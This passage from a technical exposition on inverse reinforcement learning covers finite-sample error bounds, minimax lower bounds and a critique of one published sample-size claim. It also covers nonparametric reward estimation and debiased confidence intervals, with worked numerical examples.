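Let D be an upper bound on the length of the vector Σₜ Aₜ for every trajectory and every θ, where Aₜ is the change in expected features caused by the choice at step t. With T steps, D = 2TB always works, and with deterministic transitions D = 2B is enough. Let C stand for numerical constants, which may differ from line to line. If

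n ≥ C (D/λ) log(1/δ) × max(D d*, B)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ̂ − θ°)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ°) ≤ C [ d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²) ]

The theorem also covers behaviour. The KL divergence from the expert's trajectory distribution to the fitted one exceeds the minimum possible in the ball by at most an amount of the same order. Four measures of the difference between the fitted distribution and the best one in the ball are equal up to constant factors: the KL divergence in each direction, the squared Hellinger distance, and the squared parameter error in the Hessian norm.

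The authors call 1/n a fast rate because earlier bounds on the excess loss in IRL shrank only like 1/√n. The theorem bounds the square of the parameter error, so the error itself still shrinks like 1/√n. Unlike some earlier results on reward recovery, the theorem doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

Using the constants from the proof, we can apply the theorem to the two-action example, where B, D and d* are all 1 and λ = 3/16. For δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 394 trajectories. With 1,000, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.48 with 95% probability, which is conservative by a factor of about three compared with the normal approximation's 0.14. In the gamble, the larger effective dimension raises the required sample to about 1,970. An analyst can't check the condition exactly, because λ and d* depend on the unknown θ°.

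### How the proof works

The min-max loss for the sample differs from the expected loss only in its linear term, so the two have the same curvature everywhere. Let Δ be the difference between the observed feature averages φ̄ and the expert's expected features. The proof has to show that a small Δ moves the minimum only a short distance.

The first step bounds how quickly the curvature can change. Let Z be the sum of the vectors Aₜ along a trajectory. With entropy weight 1, the second derivative of J in a direction ξ is E[(ξ·Z)²], and its derivative in a direction ζ is E[(ξ·Z)²(ζ·Z)]. Since Z has length at most D, the third derivative is at most D|ζ| times the second. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this property pseudo-self-concordance, a term they take from Ostrovskii and Bach. Moving a distance of 1/D therefore changes the curvature by at most a factor of e.

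Consider the ellipsoid around θ° in which the Hessian norm of θ − θ° is at most √λ/D. Every point in it lies within 1/D of θ°, so the curvature can't have fallen too far. The gradient of the expected loss must therefore grow as we move away from θ°:

(θ − θ°)·(∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ°)) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × (θ − θ°)ᵀ H (θ − θ°)

If θ̂ is in the ellipsoid, we can set θ = θ̂. Because θ̂ minimises the sample loss and θ° minimises the expected loss, the left side is at most (θ̂ − θ°)·Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the Hessian norm of θ̂ − θ° times √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ). Dividing both sides by the Hessian norm gives

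√((θ̂ − θ°)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ°)) ≤ 1.58 × √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ)

What remains is a bound on an average of n independent vectors. After multiplication by H^(−1/2), each trajectory's deviation from the expected features has a mean squared length of trace(ΣH⁻¹) = d*. Bernstein's inequality for vectors then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ) ≤ √(2d* log(2/δ)/n) + 4B log(2/δ)/(√λ n)

Squaring this produces the two terms in the theorem.

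The argument assumed that θ̂ is in the ellipsoid, and the sample-size condition ensures this. The curvature may be lower outside the ellipsoid, but it can't fall fast enough for the minimum to lie there unless √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ) exceeds (1 − 1/e)√λ/D. Once n satisfies the condition, Bernstein's inequality rules that out with the required probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version without the condition, but its constant grows with the radius of the ball. In the two-action example with θ between −10 and 10, this version's bound on the squared error is about 160 times larger.

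### Can any estimator do better?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound for linear rewards. Pick any parameter θ₀ with a positive definite Hessian and any neighbourhood of it, however small. For all large enough n and every estimator, some true parameter θ* in the neighbourhood satisfies, with probability at least 1/2,

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H(θ*) (θ̂ − θ*) ≥ c d/n

So even an analyst who already knows θ* to several decimal places can't beat the rate d/n for every parameter in that range. The result establishes the rate, but it is of little use for choosing a sample size because the constant c in the proof is only about 0.00014.

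The proof reduces estimation to guessing which of at least 8ᵈ candidate parameters is the true one. The candidates lie in a small ellipsoid around θ₀, separated by a distance proportional to √(d/n). They are so close that n trajectories provide at most (d/4) log 2 units of information about which is true. Identifying one of 8ᵈ candidates takes about 3d log 2 units, so by Fano's inequality any guess is wrong at least half the time. An estimator with a smaller error than the bound would allow a better guess, because the analyst could choose the candidate nearest to the estimate.

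With a correct model and deterministic transitions, d* = d, so the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions, d* can be much larger than d, as in the gamble. Maximum-likelihood IRL should close the gap, but its loss may not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in this case, even with a small table of states.

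For large samples, the one-step estimator described earlier offers a way round the problem. The min-max estimate comes from a convex problem and has an error of order 1/√n, which is accurate enough to start from. One Newton step on the log-likelihood then gives the same limiting variance as maximum likelihood. In the sample with 75 gambles and 40 wins, the min-max estimate is 1.386, and one step gives

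1.386 + (0.75 − 0.80) / (0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 1.074

which is close to the maximum-likelihood estimate of 1.099. What seems to be missing is a guarantee for a given finite n. For the likelihood, the second derivatives also vary from sample to sample when transitions are random, so a proof would have to control them as well as the gradient.

In an appendix, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a finite-sample guarantee for the behaviour that maximum likelihood predicts. If the model is correct and rewards are linear, the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's trajectories and the fitted ones is of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, for every sample size. The bound assumes that the analyst has found the global maximum of the likelihood.

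### When a small error hides a large one

An error bound in the Hessian norm can be misleading, because the norm gives little weight to directions that barely affect behaviour. If λᵢ is the curvature in one direction, a squared error of ε in the Hessian norm allows an error of up to √(ε/λᵢ) in that direction.

The loan example shows how large this can be. If the expert's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.9, the loan's weight, θ₂, barely passes the Hessian-kernel test. The loan then amounts to a bonus of 0.01θ₂ for each move that ends in state B. With θ₁ = ln 3 and θ₂ = 2, the expert switches about 75.3% of the time in A and 74.7% in B.

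The curvature per recorded step is about 0.19 for θ₁ and 0.000009 for θ₂, so an error of 1 in θ₂ counts the same in the Hessian norm as an error of 0.007 in θ₁. With 10,000 steps from this expert, the standard error is 0.023 for θ₁ and about 3.3 for θ₂, and the two errors contribute equally to the squared error in the norm. It would take about 2.1 million steps to estimate θ₂ as precisely as we can estimate θ₁ from 100.

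This is harmless for predicting the same expert's behaviour, but the impatient expert with discount factor 0.5 responds strongly to θ₂. An analyst who plans to transfer the reward should therefore check the standard error of each weight, or divide the theorem's bound by λ to bound the ordinary squared distance.

### Guarantees about the likelihood

Zeng and colleagues, in their paper on structural estimation, bound the expected log-likelihood instead of the parameter. They study discounted problems with known dynamics and rewards between 0 and R. Their objective is the min-max loss with its sign reversed. For linear rewards in a closed and bounded parameter set, with the reward of a reference action known, they state that

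n ≥ 2R² log(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

trajectories are enough for the estimate's expected log-likelihood to be within ε of the true parameter's, with probability above 1 − δ. With R = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 74,000.

The convergence rate doesn't include the number of parameters, which is suspicious. The proof starts from a bound on the gap between the objective and the expected log-likelihood. Hoeffding's inequality would give such a bound for a θ fixed in advance, but the proof applies the bound at θ̂, which depends on the data.

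A counterexample shows that this matters. Suppose there are a million equally likely starting states and γ = 0. Action 2 has reward 0, and action 1 has a separate reward between 0 and 1 in each state. The true reward of action 1 is 1 everywhere, so the expert takes it with probability 0.73. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 738 trajectories, which cover at most 738 states. In the other states, raising the reward of action 1 only lowers the objective, so its estimate is 0 and the predicted probability is 0.5. The expected log-likelihood falls short by 0.11 whichever trajectories are sampled.

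A correct version would need a bound that holds for all θ at once, and the required n would then grow with the number of parameters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem gives such a bound for problems with a last step, using d* to account for the number of parameters. Its required n also grows more slowly as ε shrinks. Reducing the excess loss from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about ten times as many trajectories under their theorem, compared with 100 times as many under the formula above.

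The algorithm's guarantee is stated in terms of the number of updates rather than trajectories. It assumes that the reward is smooth in θ and that the process settles quickly into its long-run behaviour under any policy. After K updates with a step size proportional to 1/√K, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√K, plus a term for the error in estimating Q. Zeng and colleagues give a step count of order 1/ε², where ε refers to the squared gradient, so halving the gradient itself takes about 16 times as many updates. If the errors in Q don't shrink, the algorithm stops improving at a level that depends on them.

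The experiments used simulated robots. With five demonstrations of a running robot called Half-Cheetah, the method's policy earned a return of 4,846, compared with 5,073 for the expert and 156 for behaviour cloning. In a transfer test, the method learned a reward from one demonstration by a four-legged robot. A policy trained on that reward for a disabled version of the robot earned 188, compared with 130 for AIRL and 320 for a policy trained on the true reward. These are good results for so few demonstrations, but each test used a fixed number of them, so the results provide no evidence about convergence rates.

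### Estimating a whole reward function

Without a parametric family, the analyst has to estimate a function, which usually takes more data. For a function of k variables with m derivatives, the standard benchmark for the mean squared error is n^(−2m/(2m+k)). With two derivatives and six variables, this is n^(−0.4), so reducing this error tenfold takes about 316 times as much data, compared with ten times as much when the number of parameters is fixed.

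Belomestny and colleagues study this problem for a single long recording of N steps. They assume finitely many actions, a known discount factor and entropy weight, and a recording that follows the process's long-run distribution. They first estimate the expert's policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty on complexity. They then use the estimated log-policy to select one member of the shaping equivalence class by least squares, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it.

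A bound on the KL divergence between the estimated policy and the expert's, in terms of N and the size of the policy class, gives a bound on the mean squared error of the reward. The rates are explicit for smooth Q functions and sparse ReLU networks. There is also a lower bound for data from a single recording, with the shaping function held fixed. When the transitions are unknown, the method approximates the transition operator with a finite set of functions and solves the least-squares problem by stochastic updates. The error bound then has separate terms for the policy, the approximation and the updates, so more demonstrations reduce only part of the error.

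The rates describe how fast the estimate converges to the least-squares reward, which Belomestny and colleagues present as one representative of the class. If the true reward includes a loan, the estimate may converge quickly to a reward without one.

### Confidence intervals for particular questions

An analyst often needs only one number, such as how much customers would lose if a shop removed a product. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to estimate such numbers from n independent trajectories of fixed length. The error is of order 1/√n, even if the policy and transition estimates converge more slowly. They assume a soft-optimal expert, a known discount factor, finitely many actions and choice probabilities bounded away from zero. The reward can be any bounded function.

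The target must be a smooth function of the log-policy and the transition distribution. Smooth targets include the value of a policy under a normalised reward and the coefficients of the linear function that best approximates that reward. The reward at a single point in a continuous state space isn't smooth in this sense, because it could change a lot while the log-policy changed only very near that point.

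Putting a machine-learning estimate of the policy directly into the formula for the target gives a biased result, because machine-learning methods are designed to allow some bias in order to reduce noise. Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of this bias by adding a correction, averaged over trajectories that they did not use to fit the initial estimates. For each recorded action, the correction compares a weight α(s, a) with its average under the fitted policy. The weight measures how sensitive the target is to the log-policy at that state and action. A second term makes the corresponding correction for the transitions.

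In the two-action example, the target could be log π(1) − log π(2), which is the reward of action 1 when action 2 has reward 0. Suppose a classifier gives action 1 a probability of 0.70, but its share in a large separate sample is 0.75. The uncorrected estimate is ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.847. The weights are 1/0.70 for action 1 and −1/0.30 for action 2, with an average of zero under the fitted policy. The corrected estimate is

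0.847 + 0.75/0.70 − 0.25/0.30 ≈ 1.085

The error has fallen from 0.251 to 0.013. If the classifier had given 0.725, the remaining error would be about 0.004, so halving the classifier's error removes roughly three quarters of what is left. (In this example, the correction is the same as one Newton step on the log-likelihood.)

In general, the remaining error consists of squares and products of the errors in the policy, the transitions and the weights. If each of these errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the squares and products shrink faster than 1/√n and don't affect the limiting distribution. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, under conditions of this kind, the corrected estimate is asymptotically normal, which gives valid confidence intervals, and has the smallest limiting variance possible without further assumptions about the reward.

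For a normalised reward, the weights must account for how the normalisation uses the transition distribution. The correction gains a term, multiplied by α, that compares the value of the recorded next state with its expected value. The resulting interval covers the target computed from the normalised reward, which may differ from the expert's reward.
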